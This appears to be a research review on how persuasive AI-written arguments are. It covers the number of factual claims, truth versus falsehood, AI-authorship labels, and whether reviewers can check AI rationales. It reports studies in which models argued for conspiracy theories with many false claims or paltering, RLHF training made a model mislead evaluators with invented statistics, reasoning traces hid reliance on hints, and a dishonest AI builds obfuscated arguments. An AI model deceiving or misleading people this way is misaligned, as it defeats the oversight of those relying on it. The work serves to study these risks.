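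One comparison doesn't fit this explanation well. The published figures imply that the coached debaters made only four or five factual claims per conversation, against 12 for the slowed-down AI, yet the two were equally persuasive. When the AI went from 37 claims to 12, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The drop from 12 to four or five is almost as large on a logarithmic scale, so if only the number of claims mattered, the slowed-down AI should have beaten the debaters by three or four points. The confidence interval rules that out. Perhaps the debaters chose better facts or used them more effectively.

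Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested the role of facts more directly. They asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with an AI that argued against it, and belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling it to be brief halved its word count and cut the number of claims from 26 to 18, but did not detectably reduce its persuasiveness, as belief fell by 13.8 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right evidence matters more than a lot of evidence.

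The two projects' results conflict less than they seem to. The *Just the Facts* experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. If claims had the same effect there as they did for the AI in the debater experiments, reducing their number from 26 to 18 would have lowered persuasion by about 1.5 points, which is too small a difference for the experiment to detect reliably. The evidence as a whole suggests that facts are essential, that the first few have the most effect, and that adding many more increases persuasion further. A limit on length might therefore weaken a misleading case, but it would probably weaken a sound one too.

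Even if the number of claims is what persuades people, it could do so in several ways, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to contain the one point that a particular reader finds decisive. Or readers might treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the items. A hospital panel uses the argument well if it approves a drug because the seventh of ten reasons answers its main worry, but not if it approves the drug because there were ten reasons, since an AI can produce ten reasons for almost anything.

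Most of these experiments used live conversations, but a panel is more likely to receive a document. A document seems to have most of the persuasive effect of a conversation. In the 2025 political experiments, a 200-word message was about two-thirds as persuasive as a conversation. In a second *Just the Facts* experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's own belief had 79% of the effect of a full dialogue.

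### True and false conclusions

On many political issues nobody can say which side is right, so Hackenburg's experiments can't show whether truth gives an argument an advantage. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied claims that were nearly all false. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false. The AI had permission to lie in every row of the table except the third.

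| AI | Fall in belief when it argued against | Rise in belief when it argued for | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | 11.0 | 4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 82% |

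Truth gave no consistent advantage. GPT-4o's persuasiveness did not differ significantly between arguing for and against conspiracy theories until the researchers told it to be accurate. Some newer models were more persuasive when arguing for the theories, and others when arguing against them. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5) and said they had learned more from them. Costello and colleagues suggest that arguments for a conspiracy theory seem more informative because they are more surprising.

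Lying gave no obvious advantage either. Claude's case for the theories raised belief more than Gemini's, though 41% of Claude's was false compared with 89% of Gemini's. Even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. An AI can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which psychologists call paltering. Readers are poor at noticing omissions, so paltering is probably harder for them to catch than a lie.

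Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but did not significantly weaken its arguments against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute the model's reduced success largely to these cases. But when the model did argue for the theory, its arguments had only 64% of their usual effect, and the published figures imply that these weaker arguments explain somewhat more than half of the reduction.

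A fourth newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, behaved this way without any instruction to be accurate. It promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations where researchers told it to, and belief in it fell by 14.0 points on average. Developers can evidently build models that resist such requests, but the other three companies' models complied at least 88% of the time. A reader who sees only the finished argument can't tell which kind of model wrote it or what instructions it was given.

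The researchers also tested whether the AI's effect on belief could be reversed. After an AI had promoted a theory, they told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. When the researchers corrected false claims that an AI had made while arguing against a theory, belief did not bounce back, which suggests that participants were not simply agreeing with whichever AI spoke last. However, conditions were ideal, because the correction came immediately, addressed every false claim and disclosed the deception. A panel that has read a misleading case for a drug, by contrast, may never learn that it was misled.

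Truth did have an advantage in two respects. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post and say whether they would share it. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by at most 8.8 points, even with models that had raised private belief by more than 20 points. People may be more careful with claims they must make in their own name, which would be useful in a group whose members have to give reasons aloud. However, nobody in this experiment posted anything.

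### Training on approval

In all of these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade. Ordinary rationales, where the AI explains its own answer, may also be shaped to persuade, because developers usually train chatbots on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, both get the same reward, and the chatbot can improve its score by becoming more convincing without becoming more correct.

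*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on human feedback can make a model more persuasive without making it much more accurate. A small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In one version, the reward model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of different chatbots. Training with this reward model raised the evaluators' approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how often the small model was right. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

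The same thing happened when the reward model was trained on human judgments of arguments from this same task (41.0% to 65.1%), and when a different model was rewarded for writing programs that passed two simple tests (29.6% to 47.9%). The model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves before training, but afterwards they were consistent, and some included invented statistics. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding approval. However, the models were weak by current standards, and people had only three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how a panel with an afternoon to spare would perform.

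Later work supports the mechanism. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in people's ratings passes through the reward model and makes a chatbot agree with users uncritically. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews evidence that human raters tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. It also cites the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively.

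Hackenburg's 2025 experiments come closer to Wen's result. Selecting replies for their predicted effect on opinion made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI is not known to have trained it to change political opinions, but the company's methods are secret, so something other than human approval could have caused these differences. None of this work uses a current model to repeat Wen's comparison, which measured the same people's acceptance of wrong answers before and after the model was trained.

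### Is being persuaded a mistake?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes two points against alarm. The first is that persuasion differs from manipulation. In Simon's account, persuasion changes people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation deceives them. Deliberation is meant to let people change their minds after hearing good reasons, so a ten-point shift is not in itself evidence of bad judgment.

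The experiments partly support this. People who firmly believed a conspiracy theory responded to evidence but hardly at all to persuasion without it. An argument's content also seems to matter more than its source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that warning participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its effect on their economic misconceptions by 28%, so most of the effect remained. If about four in five of an AI's factual claims are accurate, a reader who can't check them is often right to take them seriously.

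But reasons protect people only if people can check them in practice. In the debater experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought that partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as true ones. Simon's distinction also concerns what the speaker does, which the reader usually can't see.

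Simon also argues that influence will be much harder to achieve outside experiments, because people have to pay attention first. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide strong evidence for this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Opinions in that group moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

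The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the group never encountered it. Even among users who did, the estimated effect was just 0.068 standard deviations. This small effect fits the finding that persuasion depends on plenty of information, which a passing remark doesn't provide.

Persuasive effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

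Simon's second point is therefore convincing for casual conversations with chatbots, but less reassuring for people who have to make decisions. A hospital panel has set aside time to read the case for the drug, so the AI already has its attention. If the panel votes that afternoon, it doesn't matter that the effect would have faded later. For a reviewer, the large effects in the experiments are probably a better guide than the small effect in the field, although panel members with expertise, colleagues and real responsibility may be harder to persuade than paid volunteers.

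### Learning or being swayed

A change of mind counts as learning if it depends on the truth of what the person read. The most direct test is to give similar people arguments for right and wrong conclusions and compare how far they move. If they move further towards the right conclusions, the arguments have helped them tell right conclusions from wrong ones, but if they move equally far towards both, the arguments have only made them more willing to agree. By this test, participants who talked to a version of GPT-4o that was allowed to lie were, on average, persuaded but did not learn.

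Another test is to withdraw some of the evidence. If a panel learns that three of the ten claims in the case for the drug were false, its confidence should fall by roughly as much as those three claims had raised it. If its confidence hardly changes, the panel was probably responding to something else, such as the fluency of the text or the number of reasons. Costello's corrections don't settle whether people respond to the evidence, because they rebutted all the false claims at once and told participants that the AI had misled them.

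Neither test detects an argument whose facts are all true but selectively chosen. Detecting one would require showing people the most important evidence missing from the argument. Someone who has learned about the drug in general should then change their mind only a little, while someone who has seen only the favourable trials may change it completely.

Asking people whether they learned something is a poor way to measure learning, because in the debater experiments false claims were as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as true ones. A short factual quiz, preferably some weeks later, would be a better measure, though on questions of value it can test only the factual beliefs behind people's judgments.

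## Does it matter whether people know an AI wrote the argument?

When champion debaters and an AI competed to change people's minds, those people did not know whether they were talking to a debater or the AI. A hospital panel may well know, because someone has labelled the case for the drug as AI-written, or its members may guess from the style. So an argument's author can affect readers in three ways. The actual author determines what the text contains. The author named on the label can change how readers approach it. Readers who see no label, or don't believe it, may respond to the author they guess.

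Researchers need different designs to study the effects of the actual author, the stated author and the author readers guess. To isolate the effect of the actual author, they show people texts by humans and by AI without saying who wrote them. Robb Willer's group at Stanford did this with messages on policies such as a carbon tax and gun control, and the AI's messages were about as persuasive as the human ones, according to the university's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*. To isolate the effect of the stated author, researchers give everyone the same text and assign the labels at random. To study the effect of the guessed author, they ask readers who wrote the text and compare the answers with how far the readers agreed with it. This last design is the weakest because the guesses aren't assigned at random, and whatever makes a text look machine-written may also make it more or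 less convincing.

Some experiments label every text truthfully, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a case in which readers who did not know the sources rated AI-written pro-vaccination messages above those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), while readers who did know preferred the CDC's. If every reader had known the sources, one might have concluded that the AI wrote worse messages.

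### Labels on policy arguments

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) is the cleanest test on policy issues. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a message in favour of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. Some saw a label saying an expert AI model had written it, others saw a label saying a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no label.

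Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval −2.89 to +0.80), and the AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label (−1.73 to +1.96). Neither difference was significant. Labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain these results.

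The confidence intervals don't rule out a modest effect. The AI label could have reduced the message's persuasive effect by up to about 18% compared with no label, and by up to about 30% compared with a human label. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who had not believed their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance. Older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points. The researchers also chose issues on which few people hold firm views, so the experiment provides little evidence about readers who start out opposed.

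### Arguments for the other side

In four experiments with about 2,100 people, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025, *Receptive to AI*) had everyone read a message that opposed their own position, varying only the message's stated source.

| Topic | Participants | Stated AI source | Stated human source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal healthcare | 457 | ChatGPT | Another participant |
| Universal healthcare | 449 | ChatGPT | An expert on the topic |
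| Vaccination | 529 | Bard | A social media influencer |
| Gun control | 665 | PaLM 2 | An advocacy group |

In both healthcare experiments, people rated ChatGPT as less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than the human source. They rated even the expert as more biased than ChatGPT (5.06 against 4.21) and much more intent on persuading them (6.54 against 5.26). In the vaccination and gun control experiments, people said they were more receptive to the message, and more willing to share it, when it came from an AI. After reading the gun control message, people who saw the AI label also felt slightly warmer towards the other side (40.5 against 36.0 on a feeling thermometer).

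However, influencers and advocacy groups are weak comparisons for AI, since readers expect them to push a view. The expert is a fairer comparison, but for that experiment Lu and colleagues report only how people saw the source. People can also be glad to have heard the other side without changing their minds, and Lu and colleagues describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary. Tormala cautions in Stanford's account that the research is "agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate", so if an AI label makes people more receptive to opposing views, that includes false ones.

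Two experiments on conspiracy beliefs measured changes of mind. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Esther Boissin and colleagues had 955 people discuss a doubtful belief with GPT-4o, which was described to them as either an AI or an "expert". As Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points out of 100, and the description made no difference. But "expert" is ambiguous, and only 45% of those who saw it later described their partner as human. With a manipulation this weak, the experiments could easily have missed a real effect.

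*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a much more convincing human label. Its 554 participants opposed COVID-19 vaccines and believed a related conspiracy theory. Some debated the theory with a chatbot they knew was an AI. Others debated it with the same chatbot but thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, with a backstory and artificial delays to match. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points under the AI label and by 12.9 under the human label, a difference of 5.9 points (2.6 to 9.2), although the researchers had predicted that the AI label would work better.

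The true difference is probably smaller. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who suspected that their human partner was not human, which left about 181 in that group, and the AI-label group had no equivalent exclusion. Including those 87 people would shrink the gap to about 4 points if they changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, and to under 2 points if they did not change their minds at all. But other research also suggests that a human label makes arguments more persuasive. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* in Tech Policy Press describes an experiment in which believing that the AI was a human expert increased belief change, while believing that it was ChatGPT did not. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) cites studies in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments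 partly offset the loss.

### Labels on flawed arguments

If an AI label makes arguments less persuasive, it helps people reject bad ones but also makes them more likely to reject good ones. An experiment therefore has to include both good and bad arguments to test whether labels improve people's judgement. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as generalising from too few cases or defending a practice because it is traditional. Each person saw either the same label on all 32 comments or no label. They rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5 and, at the end, how much they trusted the commenter.

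| Label | Average rating of flawed comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label. Readers rated them about 1.3 points above flawed ones when the comments were labelled as AI-written, but only about half a point above when they were labelled as human-written. The human label made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad. If it had only made them more generous, sound comments would have scored higher too. People who saw "human" or "human with AI assistance" also finished about three minutes sooner and were just as confident, which suggests that they checked less.

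Readers who saw an AI label were no harder on the flawed comments than readers who saw no label, and if anything were slightly easier on them. It is unclear why readers without a label were so much stricter than those who saw a human label, since most people presumably expect a comment under a news story to come from a person. The effect is also very large compared with others in research on labels. Labels may matter less in ordinary reading, because the study's instructions drew attention to the source, participants had just read an introduction to fallacies, and half the comments were flawed.

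The two mixed labels could matter in practice because people and AI now write many documents together. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean human ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI ideas that a human had polished. A memo to a hospital panel "by Dr Smith, with AI assistance" might therefore get nearly as much credit as a human argument, even if the AI supplied most of the reasoning.

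In another experiment, disclosing the use of AI made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible, according to researchers quoted by The Debrief, a news site. A label with that effect would leave readers worse off than no label.

### When readers guess

Without a label, many readers form their own view of who wrote a message. In the policy experiment, 39% of those who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

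Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, studied how people's guesses about whether an AI wrote an answer relate to their agreement with it. They collected decisions and written justifications for 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Some scenarios were everyday choices, such as when to buy a computer. Others were moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Another 230 people each read roughly 46 answers. For each answer, they guessed whether a human or an AI had written it and said whether they agreed with the decision and the justification. They received a small bonus for correct guesses.

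People identified the source 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one, compared with 50% for random guessing. Long answers, correct spelling and a lack of first-person pronouns made them suspect an AI.

People agreed more with answers humans had actually written on everyday choices, and more with the AI's answers on the most personal dilemmas, like the one on the bridge. But in every type of scenario, they agreed less with answers they thought an AI had written. Both patterns can hold because people attributed many of the AI answers they liked to humans.

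Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, possibly a preference for one's own group. But the participants gave their guess and their opinion about the same text, so their opinion could have influenced their guess instead. For example, a reader who expects machines to be coldly calculating may disagree with an answer that would sacrifice one person for five, and then conclude that a machine wrote it. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes evidence that people do expect AI advisers to favour the greatest total benefit, and trust them less for it. Yet the two models in Garcia's study were no more inclined to reason this way than the human writers.

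Other experiments strengthen this doubt, because participants in them seemed to attribute good arguments to AI. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people take part in short online debates against a person or GPT-4. Participants who thought they had faced an AI moved further towards their opponent's view, with 37% higher odds of greater agreement (3% to 83%). Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to concede to a machine, or may have inferred from well-written arguments that a machine wrote them. Aharoni and Fernandes (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, also suspect that participants identified GPT-4's moral reasoning by its high quality. Participants had rated it above human reasoning on almost every measure before learning that a computer wrote some of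 the passages.

Guessing that an AI wrote an argument was associated with less agreement in one experiment and more in another, but neither result shows that the guess caused the difference. Garcia's finding is weaker evidence of a bias against AI than Ballot's, because in Ballot the researchers chose who saw which label. Garcia's finding also comes from models that are now several generations old.

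### Why the results differ

Perceived bias is the best-supported explanation for why AI labels help in some experiments and hurt in others. The label helped in Lu's experiments, where people thought the AI less biased than the human source, and hurt in Ballot's, where they thought it less neutral. Statistical analyses in both papers link these perceptions to the outcomes, but people may have called a source neutral because they found it convincing. DiGiuseppe and Robison manipulated perceived bias directly by warning people about ChatGPT's political bias. The warning weakened ChatGPT's arguments, and its effect was probably larger than that of the plain AI label in the policy experiment.

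It is less clear why the AI seemed neutral in one setting and biased in another. The difference probably depends partly on whom the AI was compared with, since a trainee social worker has less of an agenda than an advocacy group. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have also become warier of chatbots, and that they care more about the source when their own health is at stake. Nobody has tested either idea by repeating one experiment across several years or across topics with different stakes. The second idea also needs to be reconciled with Lu's result on vaccination, where the AI label made people more receptive.

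Researchers have only partly tested the role of people's existing attitudes to AI. Gallegos and colleagues found that experience with AI tools did not change the effect of labels on policy messages, but they did not measure whether people liked or distrusted AI. In Ballot's AI-label group, people who thought machines were better than humans at discussing their beliefs changed their minds more, but they were asked about this after the debate. General opinions about AI may not predict well how people rate AI-written contributions. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, a study based on the BBC programme *Question Time*, most participants said that AI could not contribute anything valuable to public debates, just after they had rated AI-written contributions above the real ones.

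The effect of an AI label could also depend on the kind of argument. Gallegos and colleagues point out that AI messages tend to rely on facts and logic, which readers can weigh without knowing the author. A personal story loses much of its force if nobody lived it, so a label might plausibly weaken stories more than factual arguments, but this has not been tested.

### What disclosure can do

Legislators have treated labels partly as a protection against being misled. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that the EU's AI Act requires labelling and that two bills in the US Congress would have created similar requirements. The experiments give little evidence that labels protect people in this way. Compared with no label, an AI label made almost no difference to how persuasive policy messages were and did not help people find fallacies.

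Labelling rules might have the side effect of making people less critical of unlabelled text. If people get used to seeing labels on AI text, they may start to assume that unlabelled text comes from a human, and Nahar's participants were least critical of flawed arguments when they believed a human had written them. No experiment has yet tested this effect where labels are common.

Disclosure still gives people information they may have a right to. A panel that knows an AI wrote the case for a drug knows that no clinician wrote it from experience, and that other hospitals may have received the same text. It can also ask who used the system and why. But the panel can't learn from the label "AI-generated" whether the system chose its own conclusion or was told to defend one. A label such as "The manufacturer asked an AI for the strongest case for this drug" would be far more useful. None of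 these experiments tested a label like that, and even with one, the panel would still have to judge whether the argument was good.

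## Can a reviewer check an AI's reasoning?

A hospital panel judging an AI's case for a drug can check whether the premises are true, whether the conclusion follows from them, and whether the stated reasons actually led the AI to its answer. Researchers call the last property faithfulness.

An argument can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose the AI argues that the drug will probably extend this patient's life because it extended life by three months in the main trial and she has the same cancer as the people in that trial.

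| What the panel would discover | Premises true? | Conclusion follows? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI misread the trial, which found no benefit | No | Yes | Yes |
| The trial excluded people with kidney disease, which she has | Yes | No | Yes |
| The reasons are good, but the AI recommends whatever the referring doctor's letter favours | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last case the panel can still approve the drug, because the argument is sound regardless of what produced it. Faithfulness matters when the panel can't check everything and has to rely partly on the AI's judgment. It also matters for the next patient, because an AI that copies the referring doctor is useless as a second opinion, even if its reasons look good.

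People sometimes skip even easy checks. Looking up a legal citation takes a minute, yet lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that an AI had invented.

### Does the rationale show what produced the answer?

Researchers can't read a model's reasoning directly from its internal calculations. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that they usually look for inconsistencies in its behaviour instead. In one common test, they ask a question, then ask it again with a hint such as "An expert thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and a faithful rationale would mention the expert. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which cites experiments from 2025, models trained to reason at length before answering disclosed relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. These models are still generally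 more faithful than models that don't reason first.

Other tests interfere with the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut a reasoning trace short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that part of the trace. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor given as decisive in the rationale. A hospital panel with access to the system could try this. If the AI says it recommends a drug because the patient's kidneys are healthy, the panel can resubmit the file with the kidney results changed to show failure and see whether the recommendation changes.

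Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a reasoning trace mattered. They stopped a model after every step, let it finish from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step's importance is how much it changes the probability of reaching that answer. In one geometry problem, the model paused twice to check for an error, in steps that read almost alike. The first check made no difference, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

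Steps that mattered were fairly rare, and other AI models couldn't reliably pick them out from the text. Du and colleagues studied small models solving maths problems and didn't test human readers. But if the wording doesn't reveal which steps mattered, human readers would probably struggle too.

Traces also contained fewer important steps on easier problems, where the model was often already tending toward its final answer before it wrote anything. So a rationale for a routine recommendation may reveal particularly little about where the recommendation came from. A panel is also likely to see only a summary or a justification written afterwards, which reflects the process less directly than the trace does. It is safer to treat a rationale as an argument to be checked than as a record of how the AI reached its answer.

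### When is checking worth the effort?

A rationale saves work when checking it is easier than solving the problem. Someone who wants to know whether 8,633 is prime may have to try dividing it by 24 smaller primes. If an AI says that it isn't prime because 89 × 97 = 8,633, the reader can confirm this with one multiplication. But if the AI says that 8,641 is prime because nothing divides it, checking that takes the same 24 divisions, so the rationale saves the reader no work.

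Checking an AI's rationale first takes less time on average than solving a problem unaided if V < pS, where V is the time the check takes, S is the time needed to solve the problem unaided, and p is the chance that the AI is right. This assumes that checking always exposes a wrong answer, so a reviewer spends V every time and S only when the AI is wrong, or V + (1 − p)S on average. If a panel needs two hours to assess a drug from scratch and the AI is right 70% of the time, checking first saves time if it takes less than 84 minutes. Real checks miss some mistakes, so the sensible limit is lower.

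The panel could also accept the answer unchecked, which becomes more tempting as the AI improves. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the panel will find no errors in 19 out of 20 checks, on average.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure verifiability, meaning how far a rationale helps a reader find out whether the answer is correct. A rater first judges the answer alone, and a rater then judges it with the rationale. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the AI was right and whether the first verdict was right. For each group they calculate v, the share of correct verdicts with the rationale, and they average the four:

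v_bal = ¼(v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP)

The table applies this to the 100 hypothetical recommendations from the first section, with the same totals but a new split within them.

| Group | AI's recommendation | Verdict without rationale | Cases | Correct verdicts with rationale | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Right | Accepted | 42 | 40 | 0.95 |
| FN | Right | Rejected | 28 | 16 | 0.57 |
| TN | Wrong | Rejected | 24 | 17 | 0.71 |
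| FP | Wrong | Accepted | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |

Here the panel's v_bal is 0.60, only a little above the 0.5 it would score by accepting everything, or by ignoring the rationale and never changing its mind. The score is this low mainly because the six mistakes the panel had already missed have the same total weight as the 42 easy cases.

Zhu and colleagues used AI models as raters for most of their results. To test whether the models could stand in for human raters, they compared them with 19 students on 40 maths problems. Agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues call this high, but most statisticians would call it moderate. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a rationale and 80.9% with one. They had passed a maths test to take part, so many could probably solve the problems themselves and had little to gain from a rationale.

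Making models more accurate did not make their rationales easier to verify. Further training raised one small model's accuracy on school maths problems by up to 56 percentage points, but v_bal barely changed. Training on people's preferences made that model's mistakes harder to catch. Among wrong answers that had looked right on their own, raters caught 60% after reading the rationale, down from 72% before this training. Wen and colleagues similarly found that rewarding a model for winning approval makes its mistakes more convincing.

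Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest v_bal. This may be partly because the questions that strong models still get wrong are also hard for raters, and sorting questions into two difficulty levels only roughly corrects for that.

Better wording didn't reliably help either. Simplifying the rationales or breaking them into numbered steps lowered v_bal on the school maths problems, and adding expressions of doubt hardly changed it. Adding new information did help. For maths, the researchers had a model compare each rationale with other attempts at the same problem and point out disagreements, which raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. This didn't work consistently on factual questions, where a stronger model had to check each claim and mark the doubtful ones in the text, which raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09. For the most capable systems, a stronger model may not exist, so a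 human expert or a reliable database would have to check the claims.

### What happens when people look things up?

People can also look for outside information themselves. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. In its second study, 106 British freelancers answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave their initial view, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. They knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

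After about 16 hours of research each, participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, no better than the AI alone. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help. Another ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answers and also averaged 73%. But their scores varied far more, and two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen the answers. Seeing the AI's answers seems to have moved people towards its level of accuracy, although ten people are too few to be sure.

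Research also made participants more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer, which the researchers offered to the second group they recruited, did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They suspect that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. (In their first study, people who read arguments for both answers did better on questions the AI got wrong.)

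A reviewer can check several of an AI's factual claims and still miss the error in its argument. Suppose a wrong argument for a drug makes ten factual claims, nine of them true. A panel member who looks up three at random has a 70% chance of finding nothing wrong. If she began 75% sure of the conclusion, and correct arguments always pass this test, three successful checks should make her only about 81% sure, though she may feel much surer. The argument's framing could also influence what she looks up. If it discusses survival, she will probably look up survival figures and not the cheaper treatment that it never mentions.

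It is reasonable to become somewhat more confident in an answer after a check supports it, even if the answer later proves wrong. But people who interpret their findings correctly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers, because their searches will sometimes expose the mistake. Recchia's participants became more confident on average, so bad luck alone doesn't explain the increase. Confirmation bias may not be the only other cause. GPT-4 learned much of its information from the web, and the pages that led to its errors may have misled the participants too.

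### Flaws that nobody can find

Looking things up works better on a short argument than on one with hundreds of steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) studies obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody can locate. Its example again involves prime numbers, this time with hundreds of digits. A quick test can show that a number this large is not prime without revealing what divides it. A dishonest AI can still claim that the number is prime, split all the smaller numbers into ranges, and assert that each range contains no divisor. At least one of these assertions must be false, but to show which, an opponent would have to find a divisor. This can be so hard that some encryption systems rely on the difficulty.

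In the simplest form of AI debate, the opponent picks the weakest claim in the first AI's argument, the first AI breaks it into smaller claims, and they continue until a person can check what remains. This method fails when the opponent knows the argument is wrong but can't tell which claim to pick. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

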